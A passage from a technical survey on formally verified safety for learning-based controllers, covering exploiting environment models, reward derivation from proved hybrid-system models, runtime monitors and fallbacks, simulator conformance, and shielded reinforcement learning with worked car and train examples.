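$$\text{env}:\quad x_c := *;\ ?\Big(x_c - x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}\Big)$$

This looks harmless, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. The safety controller then passes the request on if the car would stay short of the obstacle even at full acceleration $A$ for the next $T$ seconds:

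$$x_c - x \ge vT + \frac{AT^2}{2}$$

This test is too weak, because it ignores how fast the car will be going at the end of the period.

Suppose the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle, $T$ is 1 s, $A$ is 2 m/s² and $b$ is 3 m/s². The nominal controller requests 1.8 m/s². Even full acceleration would move the car only 1 m in that second, so the safety controller allows the request. A second later the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop and has 0.1 m left. Stopping in time would require braking at more than 16 m/s², which an ordinary car cannot do.

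On the road, the car hits the obstacle. The model excludes this crash because the next round begins by choosing the obstacle's position again, and the test discards every position less than 0.54 m ahead of the car. The obstacle therefore can't stay where it was. The theorem covers only the model's runs, so it is still true despite the crash.

A simulator with a stationary obstacle would show the crash just over a second into the drive. Anyone who assumed the theorem was right would attribute the crash to a fault in the simulator.

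### Checking that the proof tests the controller

Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller "exploiting", because it gets its proof by forcing the environment to cooperate. Their remedy is an extra condition on the invariant. The engineer first states which changes in the environment must always remain possible, as a relation $R$ between old and new values. Here the obstacle must be able to stay where it is or move further away. If $\zeta$ is the invariant, $s$ the car's state, and $e$ and $e'$ the old and new positions of the obstacle, the condition is

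$$\zeta(s,e) \wedge R(e,e') \rightarrow \langle \text{env} \rangle\,(e = e')$$

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run", whereas square brackets would mean "after every run". The model must therefore be able to make each change in $R$ from every state that satisfies the invariant.

The original proof used the invariant $x \le x_c$, which fails this condition. When the car is at 0.9 m and moving at 1.8 m/s towards an obstacle at 1 m, it satisfies the invariant, but the model can't leave the obstacle in place. A stronger invariant, $v^2 \le 2b(x_c - x)$, meets the condition because it requires the car to be able to stop. After the first second, the left side is 3.24 and the right side is 0.6, so the faulty controller doesn't preserve this invariant and the proof correctly fails.

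A controller can also pass because nothing in the model ever tests it. In another of their examples, they assume that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in $T$ seconds than its stopping distance, $v^2/2b$. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this keeps the car safe whatever the safety controller does. But it also means the car can never move, because the car starts at rest with a stopping distance of zero, so the nominal controller may not request any forward acceleration.

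The engineer can detect this by removing the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the invariant still holds, the original theorem does not show that the controller makes the system safe. Showing that the model has at least one safe run would not reveal the mistake, because a car that never moves also has safe runs.

The corrected safety controller also checks that the car could still stop after a period of full acceleration. In the example, this would require 1.67 m of free road, so the controller would brake instead of passing the request on.

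| Model | Ordinary proof | Proof with the added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty controller, obstacle forced to move | succeeds | fails |
| Faulty controller, never tested | succeeds | fails |
| Corrected controller | succeeds | succeeds |

Unlike the ordinary proof, the added checks can distinguish the three. KeYmaera X proves these checks too, but they only compare parts of the model with one another, so a model with the wrong value of $b$ would pass. The engineer also has to think of the right relation $R$, because the model may again rule out a change that $R$ omits.

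### Turning the proved model into a reward

If the model is right and the policy does not follow it, training can use the model directly. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) derives the safety part of a reward from a proved model instead of having it written by hand.

They begin with ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method for turning a model into a formula that a program can check while the system runs. The formula compares values before and after a decision. For the toy car from the beginning, Prebet and colleagues give it as

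$$p^+ = p\ \wedge\ p + Tv^+ > 0\ \wedge\ t^+ = 0$$

where the plus signs mark the values after the controller has acted. The decision must leave the position alone, choose a permitted velocity and reset the clock.

A formula is either true or false, but a reward should also show how badly a decision broke the rule. Qian and Mitsch therefore replace each inequality with its margin. They take the smaller of two margins for "and" and the larger for "or". At 2 m from the wall with $T$ = 0.5 s, a velocity of −3.9 m/s scores 0.05 and −4.5 m/s scores −0.25.

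A satisfied equation such as $p^+ = p$ has a margin of exactly zero, so including it would prevent the smallest margin from ever being above zero, however safe the velocity. The method therefore skips equations that hold and uses the rest of the formula. Qian and Mitsch prove that a positive score then always means that the decision satisfies the formula and a negative score always means that it violates the formula, while a score of zero can mean either.

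In the basic version, the agent receives the ordinary reward for making progress, plus the negative score when it violates the formula. A safe decision gets no bonus for a wider margin, because that could teach the agent to stay far from every limit and make little progress.

A single score may compare metres with metres per second squared, so the designer has to decide how much each part matters. Qian and Mitsch provide scaling functions that change a score's size but not its sign. One, which they call a strong penalty, cubes negative scores. This turns −2 into −8 but −0.25 into about −0.016, so it reduces the penalty for small violations. Another of their examples increases that penalty by taking the cube root of scores between −1 and 0, which turns −0.25 into about −0.63.

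### What the derived reward taught a car

The experiment used LongiControl, a simulator in which a car drives along a road as fast as the speed limits allow. The limit is 50 km/h for the first 250 m, 80 km/h until 500 m, 40 km/h until 750 m, and 50 km/h after that. Every 0.1 s the agent chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s².

Qian and Mitsch adapted a formal model from a proof about the European train control system. If the next limit is $d$, the car must brake once the distance to it is no more than

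$$\frac{v^2-d^2}{2B} + \Big(\frac{A}{B}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\Big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the greatest acceleration and braking, and $\varepsilon$ is the control period. A car doing 80 km/h has to start braking about 66 m before the 40 km/h zone. The derived reward penalises it from that point on if it does not brake, well before it breaks the limit.

Some agents trained with the basic version stayed below every speed limit and kept a larger margin than the baseline agent, trained with a hand-written penalty for speeding. Others drove too fast where the next limit was lower than the current one. The baseline agent scored highest on the original reward. Training converged after 1,250 epochs with the derived reward and 3,000 for the baseline, but the baseline's learning rate was ten times higher, so the reward may not explain the difference.

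Qian and Mitsch connected the model to the simulator by hand, and another part of their experiment shows how much depends on that connection. In one setup, $d$ stood for the next speed limit, while in the other they deliberately let it stand for the current one to see whether this would change what the agent learned. With the current limit, the formula accepts a car that is still doing 80 km/h as it reaches the 40 km/h sign. One agent learned to do roughly that and entered the slower zone too fast. The proved model was the same in both setups, and no theorem covers the choice of which simulator variable to call $d$.

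The derived reward gives the training and the proof a shared origin, but it doesn't prove anything about the resulting policy. Training maximises average reward, so an agent may accept occasional penalties in exchange for faster progress. Qian and Mitsch therefore suggest adding a shield.

They also tried a potential-based reward, which adds the change in a safety score $\Phi$ from one state to the next:

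$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma$ = 1, the value they used, these terms cancel over a run and leave only the difference between the last score and the first. This form is popular because it can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The same property is a weakness for safety, because if the original reward favours a dangerous policy, the extra term will not correct it.

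A reward derived from the model would still have helped in the highway study, where the front cars rarely braked hard, because it would have penalised a network for following too closely whether or not the front car braked. Like the verifier, the formula checks only the controller's choice, so it would not have revealed the faulty brake command.

### One source for the model and the simulator

Engineers can write only one description and generate the other from it, instead of correcting one to fit the other. For example, MoGym turns formal models written in JANI, a language that several model checkers can read, into environments for reinforcement learning. It builds on Momba, a Python library for working with JANI models. Generating the environment from the model removes the errors that arise when two people implement the same specification separately, such as giving a brake command two different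 meanings.

A generated simulator should produce only behaviours that the model allows, but it may miss some of the dangerous ones. The toy car's model lets the controller act after any time up to 0.5 s. A simulator has to choose a specific time in each round, and the model gives no rule for choosing it. If the simulator chooses uniformly between 0 and 0.5 s, only one round in fifty lasts longer than 0.49 s, so the designer has to make the hard cases common enough for the policy to learn from them. Models with differential equations also need a numerical method, which can bring back the crashes seen with Euler's method.

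The larger danger is that a mistake in the source now appears in both descriptions, so comparing them no longer reveals it. A simulator that matched the model with the moving obstacle, for example, would have to move the obstacle out of the way whenever the car came too close to stop. A policy trained there could learn to accelerate towards obstacles, and the proof, the training runs and the tests would all indicate that this was safe.

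A common source is therefore no evidence that the model fits the deployed system. It proves agreement between the model and the simulator only if someone has also proved the generator correct.

### Do a model checker and a simulator read the same diagram alike?

Engineers who design cars and aircraft often use Simulink to draw a system as a diagram of connected blocks. The Simulink simulator runs the diagram, and a model checker can try to prove properties of it. Both start from the same file but may interpret it differently.

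A checker can prove something that is false in the simulator if it uses ordinary arithmetic or rounds at a different point. For example, Simulink's int8 numbers run from −128 to 127, so 127 × 2 doesn't fit. Depending on a setting, the simulator returns 127 or wraps round to −2. If a block divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 12, the simulator returns 4, but a program that rounded down after each operation would return 0.

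Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, tested two checkers against the simulator. Simulink Design Verifier is the manufacturer's own tool, and SMTMC translates a diagram into logical formulas for an automatic solver. For each test, a program chose a block, its settings and its inputs, ran the simulator and recorded the output. The checker then had to prove that the block produces exactly that output. The 2,168 tests covered ten types of block and every pair of the chosen settings and values.

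Ishii and colleagues treated the simulator as the authority. Simulink's documentation leaves many details of the arithmetic open, so often the only way to find out what a block does is to run it. They acknowledge that the simulator may itself contain bugs.

SMTMC passed every test, and the manufacturer's tool passed 94% in its 2020 version and 96% in its 2025 version. These figures can mislead about both tools. Ishii and colleagues corrected SMTMC during the study and repeated the tests until it passed, so its perfect score shows that the debugging worked, but not how SMTMC would do on new tests. The manufacturer's tool gave no wrong answers in this part of the study. Nearly all its failures were refusals to analyse computations with infinite results, and the rest, all in the older version, were timeouts.

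The wrong answers came from a harder test, in which Ishii and colleagues replaced some of the fixed inputs with ranges and compared the two checkers' verdicts. The verdicts agreed in 80% of cases for the older version of the manufacturer's tool and 90% for the newer one. Many of the disagreements were again timeouts or undecided cases. But the older version wrongly declared 57 properties valid, and the newer one 101. In each of these cases, some run with an infinite result violated the property. The newer version made more such errors partly because it reached verdicts where the older one had not.

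A wrong "valid" is worse than a timeout because it looks exactly like a proof. For example, if the sum of two very large numbers overflows to infinity, a checker that ignores runs with overflow may confirm that the sum stays below a limit that the simulator will then exceed.

All of this evidence comes from tests, which can expose a disagreement but can't rule one out. Each test contained only one block, so the tests would have missed errors that appear only when several blocks interact. They also used at most ten sample values per data type. A project that relies on a checker could still use the method with little effort, by testing the block types and value ranges that its own diagrams contain.

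### Comparing two simulators

Developers often replace a slow simulator with a faster one and want to know whether a policy will behave the same in both. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that writes and repairs programs, to produce fast versions of five environments. These included Pong, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run) and a Pokémon battle simulator.

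Under their definition, the two programs are equivalent only if the same random seed and actions make them produce identical observations and rewards and end at the same time. For HalfCheetah, where physical quantities vary continuously, each observed value may differ by up to 0.001 at each step.

They test this in layers. They first test single components, for example by checking that the matrix describing the robot's masses is symmetric, as physics requires. Then they test components working together. Next, they run the programs side by side for 100 complete episodes and compare every step. Finally, they run policies trained in each version in both versions, and the scores should agree.

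In the Pokémon simulator, tests of single components caught 68% of the bugs, tests of interactions 24%, and whole episodes only 8%. When the agent had only whole episodes, it failed to produce a working HalfCheetah in 42 attempts. The episodes showed that the robot's motion was wrong but not that one force had the wrong sign. With all the layers of tests, the agent needed five attempts. The same approach should help when a simulator disagrees with an executable version of a formal model, since a crash at the end of a long run gives little information about which equation caused it.

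All five environments passed the 100 episodes. If the episodes are a random sample, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of similar episodes would reveal a difference. This result resembles the approximate trace conformance described earlier, but only for the action sequences tested.

The comparison of trained policies is less convincing than the paper claims. For each environment, Karten and colleagues chose a margin and tested whether the average scores in the two versions differed by less than that. For HalfCheetah, the margin was 100 points. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points in that version and 1,133 in the reference version, a difference of 107. The test can't succeed when the measured difference is larger than the margin, but the paper lists the two versions as equivalent. Scores also varied so much between training runs, with standard deviations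 of about 600, that ten runs could hardly have shown whether the versions were equivalent.

In the Pokémon experiments, a policy trained in the original simulator won 31.3% of its games in both versions, and one trained in the new version won 40.6% in both. The two versions therefore seem to implement the same game. But the paper defines the gap as the difference in quality that results from training in one version instead of the other, and by that definition the gap is large. Perhaps the new version, which is faster, allowed more training.

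Average scores are weak evidence for safety, since a policy can score well on average and still crash in rare cases. Karten and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison as policies improve, because a stronger policy may reach states that weaker ones never visit. For a safety argument, the comparison should include the policy that will be deployed, along with policies trained to look for differences.

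Agreement between two programs also doesn't show that they are right, since two programs built from the same wrong rules would match perfectly. One of the five environments was a card game whose rules Karten and colleagues had collected from websites. An early attempt used the rules of a different card game. Component tests and a check against the official rules revealed the mistake.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

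When the simulator leaves out dangerous situations that the model allows, the verifier's counterexamples identify some of them. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch) proposes using these counterexamples for retraining. The paper sketches a larger framework and reports no experiment.

The framework starts from an incomplete specification, which might list driving situations without the actions that are safe in them, or actions without the conditions under which they are safe. Some tools complete it by calculating the largest safe control envelope, and others by summarising what an existing network does. A theorem prover then checks the completed specification. The same specification is the source of the monitor, the safety part of the reward and the condition that a verifier checks on the trained network. If the network fails, the engineer can retrain it on the counterexamples,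 divide the failed regions into smaller ones and try to certify some of those, or use a safeguard wherever the network is known to be wrong.

Many learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an action will turn out. If the critic in this framework predicts a good outcome for an action that the envelope forbids, the prediction may be too high or the envelope too restrictive. Mitsch lists telling these two cases apart as an open challenge.

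Retraining on counterexamples would go roughly as follows. The verifier returns regions in which the network chooses a forbidden action, and the simulator starts some of its training runs there. After the network trains for a while, the verifier searches again, and the cycle repeats. This improves coverage because the verifier searches all the states the specification allows, including those the simulator never reaches from its usual starting positions.

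The network may not learn much from a counterexample's starting state alone. In the highway study, simulations from the first network's counterexamples produced about one crash for every 28 regions when the front cars drove ordinarily, and one for every four when they made emergency stops. In most runs with ordinary front cars, the network would have made a forbidden choice and received no penalty. Either the simulator has to reproduce the other car's worst behaviour as well as the starting state, or a reward derived from the model has to penalise the forbidden choice, whether or not a crash follows.

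A network that handles every known counterexample may still be unsafe. Training changes a network's behaviour everywhere, not only in the states it is trained on, so correcting one region can introduce a mistake in another, and the list of counterexamples may not get shorter from one round to the next. At the speed of the highway study's searches, ten rounds would take about a day or more of verification alone. If a search finds no counterexamples, that proves the network obeys the model's rule, whether or not it was trained on counterexamples.

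## Can a mismatch be caught while the system learns or runs?

A network that obeys the model's rule is safe only while the car and the road behave as the model allows. Tests before deployment can make that likely, but tyres wear, brakes heat up and other drivers do unexpected things. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that compares each step of the drive with the model. The proof covers the drive as long as every step matches. After a mismatch, the controller can switch to a safer action, and a learning system can revise its assumptions.

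### From a proof to a runtime check

ModelPlex, the method of Mitsch and Platzer that supplied the reward formula above, derives these checks from a proved model. For the toy car, the question at the end of each round is whether the model could have produced the new position, velocity and clock reading from the old ones. In dL this is

$$\langle \text{ctrl};\ \text{plant} \rangle\,(p = p^+ \wedge v = v^+ \wedge t = t^+)$$

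where the plus signs mark the new values. The monitor needs angle brackets, because a single run that explains the observation is enough.

A computer in a car can't evaluate this formula directly, since it contains a free choice of velocity and a differential equation. KeYmaera X removes both in advance. The free choice becomes "there is a velocity $v$", the test becomes a condition on $v$, and the differential equation gives way to its solution, which puts the car at $p + vs$ after $s$ seconds:

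$$\exists v\,\big(p + Tv > 0 \wedge \exists s\,(0 \le s \le T \wedge p + vs = p^+ \wedge v = v^+ \wedge s = t^+)\big)$$

The last two equations fix $v$ and $s$, so both can be replaced by the observed values. What remains is arithmetic:

$$p + Tv^+ > 0\ \wedge\ 0 \le t^+ \le T\ \wedge\ p^+ = p + v^+t^+$$

The model monitor checks that the car chose a permitted velocity, that the next observation came in time, and that the car is where that velocity would have taken it.

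Each step of the derivation is a proof step, which protects against mistakes that are easy to make by hand. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, the model sets the clock to zero and the clock then runs while the car moves, so the correct condition is $0 \le t^+ \le T$. An engineer writing the condition by hand might instead require $t^+ = 0$, because the model sets the clock to zero.

The controller monitor, the kind of formula that Qian and Mitsch turned into a reward, checks only the controller's decision. It runs before the command reaches the motor, so it can stop a bad command. The model monitor runs at the start of the next round, after the car has moved.

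Suppose the toy car is 2 m from the wall, $T$ is 0.5 s, and the controller chooses −2 m/s. The controller monitor accepts this command. The motor runs 5% too fast, so half a second later the car is at 0.95 m instead of 1 m. The model monitor's last condition fails while the car is still almost a metre from the wall. The controller monitor would never detect this fault, because every command it checks is permitted.

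Mitsch and Platzer prove that a drive is safe as long as the model monitor holds. If $\nu_0, \nu_1, \dots, \nu_n$ are the observed states and $\chi_m$ is the monitor, then

$$\nu_0 \models \text{init}\ \text{ and }\ (\nu_i,\nu_{i+1}) \models \chi_m \text{ for all } i < n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nu_n \models \text{safe}$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The proof links the steps together. Each observed step is one the model could take, so the whole sequence is a run of the model, and the safety theorem covers it. This turns the condition $\rho(\gamma) \subseteq \rho(\alpha^*)$, which nobody can prove for a real car, into one that a program can test for the drive in progress.

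The checks take little computation while the system runs, because the hard mathematics is done beforehand. The computer only inserts numbers into a formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. Mitsch and Platzer generated controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system. Their faster procedure took between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds to generate each monitor, and the resulting formulas contained between 12 and 163 operators.

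### Switching to a fallback before it is too late

When a monitor's check fails, a fallback controller takes over with a simple action that the proof has shown to be safe, such as braking. The switch has to happen while that action still works. A monitor that checked only the safety condition would detect a crash only after it happened. Checking the invariant instead would not help for the toy car, because its invariant is almost the same as the safety condition, that $p$ is positive.

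Even the model monitor can detect a mismatch too late. In the drive from the first example, the car is 2 m from the wall and moving at −3.9 m/s, and the controller next acts after 0.7 s. The monitor correctly detects that this delay exceeds the 0.5 s limit, but by then the car is 73 cm beyond the wall.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which asks before each action whether the car would stay safe even if its motion departed somewhat from the model. The engineer has to state how large the departure can be. Suppose the toy car's true velocity may differ from the commanded one by up to $\delta$. The car is then safe for the next $T$ seconds if it is in front of the wall now and

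$$p + T(v^+ - \delta) > 0$$

With $\delta$ = 0.2 m/s, the envelope at 2 m ends at −3.8 m/s instead of −4 m/s. By the theorem for this monitor, if the current state satisfies the invariant and the prediction monitor holds, every state the car can reach before the next check also satisfies the invariant. The car can therefore still act if the model monitor then reports a mismatch.

That theorem assumes that the real car's motion stays within $\delta$ of the model between checks and that the next check comes within $T$ seconds. The 0.7 s delay breaks the second assumption, so this prediction monitor would not have covered that drive either. Mitsch and Platzer show how to model a slow clock, but the engineer must again know a limit on how slow it can be. They write that without any limit on the deviation, a fallback is only a best effort to reduce the danger.

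The fallback has to tolerate the deviation too. Standing still is always safe in the toy model. But if the car can drift at 0.2 m/s when it should be standing still, it can move up to 10 cm in half a second. From 5 cm away it may touch the wall, so a safe fallback has to back away. A car on a motorway can't do that, so its invariant has to include the extra room from the start.

Mitsch and Platzer ran the monitors together in a simulation of a water tank that must not overflow. The controller acted every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds it requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a small extra inflow that the model did not include raised the water level. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were correct, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small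 enough for the fallback to keep the level below the maximum. The simulation illustrates the method, but one run of a simple system does not show how often the fallback acts in time.

### Learning inside the proved envelope

These monitors can also protect a system that is still learning. In Justified Speculative Control, the algorithm that Fulton and Platzer proposed in 2018, each round has three steps:

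1. Check with the model monitor whether the last step fits the model.
2. If it does, let the learning algorithm choose among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If it does not, let the learning algorithm choose any action at all.

Fulton and Platzer remove the restriction when something has gone wrong, since the model was its only justification. This is the opposite of switching to a fallback, and it may look reckless. But suppose the model permits only full braking near an obstacle, and the road turns out to be icy. Locked wheels may slide further than gently braked ones, so the rule might forbid the better action.

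While the environment fits the model, the theorem described at the beginning guarantees that every state the agent visits is safe, even during training. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, but it assumes that the agent observes the full state. Once a step falls outside the model, nothing is proved about the actions that follow.

The guarantee does not automatically return when later steps fit the model again. The permitted actions are safe only from states that satisfy the invariant, and the unmodelled step may have taken the car out of those states. For example, an unexpected event might leave the car travelling at 30 m/s, 20 m from a stationary obstacle. Even if the road then behaves exactly as modelled and the controller monitor permits only braking, the car would need 90 m to stop at a deceleration of 5 m/s².

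Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated cruise control, in which a car should follow another without hitting or losing it. They used Q-learning, which learns the expected future reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps. In the disturbed environment, an error with a 5% probability suddenly moved the cars two units closer together.

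| Training | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted, with disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unrestricted, with disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row agrees with the theorem, but the other results are weaker evidence. According to the paper's text, the restricted agent fell behind less often, but the figures show the reverse. The restricted agent lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states and avoided crashes mostly by staying far away. The unrestricted agent still crashed from 82% of the states after 100,000 steps, hardly fewer than after 1,000, so it had barely learned the task. Comparing the two agents therefore doesn't show how the restriction would affect a competent learner.

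There were only five crashes in the disturbed environment, partly because the model was right most of the time. Fulton and Platzer attribute all five to the injected errors. They also tried rewarding the agent, when it left the model, for getting closer to behaviour that the model describes. Crashes fell from 3 to 2 with disturbances at 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. These differences are small, and the paper gives only one count for each setting, so they may be due to chance.

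### Keeping several proved models

If an agent has only one model and that model fails, it has no other model to use. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent may take an action only if every remaining model permits it. After each step, it discards the models whose monitors reject what it observed. With fewer models left, the agent has more actions to choose from.

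For example, suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 52 m away and decides once a second whether to coast or brake fully. It has two models, a dry road on which it brakes at 8 m/s² and a wet road on which it brakes at 4 m/s². Coasting is safe if the car could still stop after another second at its current speed:

$$\text{distance} \ge vT + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This requires 45 m on the dry road and 70 m on the wet one. Only the dry model permits coasting, so the car has to brake, and its speed a second later shows which model was wrong.

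| Speed after one second | Distance left | Discarded model | Stopping distance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 36 m | wet road | 9 m |
| 16 m/s | 34 m | dry road | 32 m |

In both cases the car can still stop. If the road is dry, the car may coast for a second and reach 24 m from the obstacle. The dry model then permits another second of coasting because it requires only 21 m, while the wet model would have required 30 m. The car can therefore coast again only because the wet model has been discarded.

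Coasting would not have distinguished the two models, because both predict the same motion. The paper therefore describes a version of the algorithm that sometimes requires an action whose result the remaining models predict differently, provided they all allow it. If, in every state, each wrong model can be exposed by some safe action, the agent eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1.

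Keeping several models also helps with errors that no safety margin can fix, such as the earlier example of a reversed command sign. Suppose the toy car may move in the commanded direction or the opposite one. From 2 m away, any speed below 4 m/s is safe in both models, and driving at 0.1 m/s for half a second is enough to find out which model is right.

Fulton and Platzer (2019) reduce the work of writing all these models and their proofs with verification-preserving model updates, which are programs that change a model and its proof together. One update inserts a measured value for an unknown constant, another adds a disturbance and adjusts the controller to allow for it, and a third replaces a fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle. A fourth learns linear equations of motion from recorded data and builds a controller and a proof for them.

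One test used a cruise control whose acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor, which changed between training runs but stayed the same within each. Over 1,000 runs, the agent with several candidate models never violated the safety condition. It had 204 fewer crashes than Justified Speculative Control and earned more reward. However, one of the candidate models always had the correct factor, as the safety theorem requires.

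If none of the models is right, the theorem gives no protection. Suppose the road in the braking example is icy and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². After one second of full braking the car is doing 17 m/s, which shows that both models are wrong. It is then 33.5 m from the obstacle and needs about 48 m to stop. It could not have stopped in time even at the start, when it needed about 67 m, so no controller could use the discovery to prevent the collision.

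The published algorithm permits an action if all the remaining models permit it, so when no models remain, it permits every action, including full throttle. A practical version would need a separate rule for this case, such as braking fully and alerting a person.

A system can fit none of the models without immediately refuting them all. Suppose the brakes deliver 8 m/s² when cold but only 4 m/s² after heavy use. The first second of braking leads the algorithm to discard the wet model permanently. The car then coasts to within 12 m of the obstacle at 12 m/s, with a predicted stopping distance of 9 m. If the brakes have faded by then, it needs 18 m and hits the obstacle at almost 7 m/s. Keeping the wet model would have prevented the collision.

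The paper partly addresses such changes with a version that restores the full list whenever the car begins a new task, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after an intersection. This works if the environment changes only at those moments. An engineer who expects brakes to fade could instead keep one model that allows any deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s². The car would then be safe in all these cases except on ice, but it could never use the full strength of its brakes.

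### Measuring the unknown part at run time

A finite list of models cannot include every possible value of an unknown number, such as a braking deceleration that could be anything above 3 m/s². *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a single theorem in which such a quantity remains a symbol, and lets the system estimate its value while it runs.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. Its actual acceleration depends on the command $u$ through a linear formula with two unknown constants:

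$$a = \theta u + \varphi$$

The proof needs only a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ on the first constant and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$ on the second, not their true values. The strongest braking command, $-B$, then gives a deceleration of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$. The proof, done beforehand, shows that the train is safe for all values within the bounds. It must also show that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and that at least one action always remains available. When measurements tighten the bounds during the journey, the train may brake later, and the proof still holds.

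A simplified case with one unknown shows how much the measurements can gain. Suppose the train's proof initially relies on a deceleration of 3 m/s², so from 30 m/s it has to allow 150 m for stopping. The true value is 5 m/s². A sensor measures the deceleration with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 m/s². After $n$ independent measurements with average $m$, a lower bound that fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ is

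$$m - \frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. One measurement of 5 m/s² gives a bound of about 2.6 m/s², which is worse than the value the train already had. If 25 measurements average 5 m/s², the bound is about 4.5 m/s² and the train needs only about 99 m.

Every such update uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. With a budget of $10^{-6}$, the train could make a hundred updates at $10^{-8}$ each. The smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound in the example only slightly, from 4.52 to 4.44 m/s². Once the budget is used up, the train keeps the last bounds, which still protect it.

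The learning agent can decide when to update the bounds and how to weight each measurement, but it must do so without knowing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable readings and drop the others, which Feng and colleagues compare to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The system also must not reuse a measurement in a later round.

The unknown quantity can also vary from place to place. In another example, a train runs on a track whose slope nobody has measured in advance. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the pull of the slope changes along the track. If that limit is 0.001 m/s² per metre, an upper bound of 0.1 m/s² at one point becomes 0.2 m/s² a hundred metres further on. Measurements therefore become less informative with distance, and the agent has to balance a few recent ones against many older ones.

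Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. They illustrate the framework on four case studies and show that an agent can learn how to use its budget. The framework is more flexible than a list of models, but it still requires what they call a compatible environment, in which the equations have the right form and the sensor errors follow the stated distribution.

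If the sensor in the braking example always reads 0.5 m/s² too high, 25 measurements average about 5.5 m/s² and give a bound of about 5.02 m/s², which is above the true value. More measurements increase the error by moving the bound closer to 5.5 m/s². With adaptation, the engineer no longer needs to know the true value in advance, but still has to justify the formula and the sensor model.

Papers from 2026 extend the idea to other kinds of model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns Markov decision processes, which give a probability for each possible next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a system's motion and how uncertain that prediction is. Feng and colleagues object that the guarantees of earlier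 methods based on Gaussian processes rest on assumptions that are hard to check. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in models that allow a range of probabilities, a shield can always be carried out if it never runs out of permitted actions for any transition in that range.

REVEL, a method that Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri published in 2020, combines a neural network with a simpler program that serves as its shield, and improves both during training. A verifier checks each new version of the shield, so the agent can explore safely throughout. The verifier always uses the same worst-case model of the environment, which the designers fix before training. In the braking example, REVEL could learn a better way to drive with brakes assumed to deliver at least 4 m/s², but it would not revise that figure if the brakes actually delivered 8 m/s² or only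 3.

### What a monitor can miss

A monitor compares the model with sensor readings, so faulty sensors can make a bad step look like a good one. If the toy car's position sensor always reads 30 cm too high, the error cancels when the monitor compares the old position with the new one. Every step appears to fit the model until the car hits the wall with the sensor still reading 30 cm.

Ordinary sensor noise causes the opposite problem. The monitor's equation $p^+ = p + v^+t^+$ almost never holds exactly for measured values, so an exact monitor would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model. If each position reading may be wrong by up to 10 cm, the observed and predicted positions may differ by up to 20 cm, because both the old and the new reading can be wrong.

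That tolerance can hide other faults. Suppose the sensor always reads 10 cm too much, which is within its specification, and the motor runs 5% too fast. Early steps at lower speeds differ from the prediction by less than 10 cm, so the monitor accepts them. Then, at a reading of 2 m, the controller allows for the sensor error and may choose −3.79 m/s. If it does, the car starts 1.9 m from the wall, moves 1.99 m, and crashes. The proof would have covered this drive only if the model had included both errors.

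Monitors are better at finding faults that produce large, visible effects. In the highway simulator, a model monitor would have rejected the first step on which the car sped up after a brake command. The usual fallback is to brake, so avoiding a collision would then depend on the gap and on whether any other command worked as modelled.

A simulator that constantly departs from the model can leave the agent almost unprotected during training. Fulton and Platzer lift the restriction on actions whenever the last step does not fit the model, so if hardly any step fits, the shield rarely restricts the agent. Prebet and colleagues avoided this in the highway environment by leaving out the check on the motion, but their shield then could not detect that the simulator was violating the theorem's assumptions.

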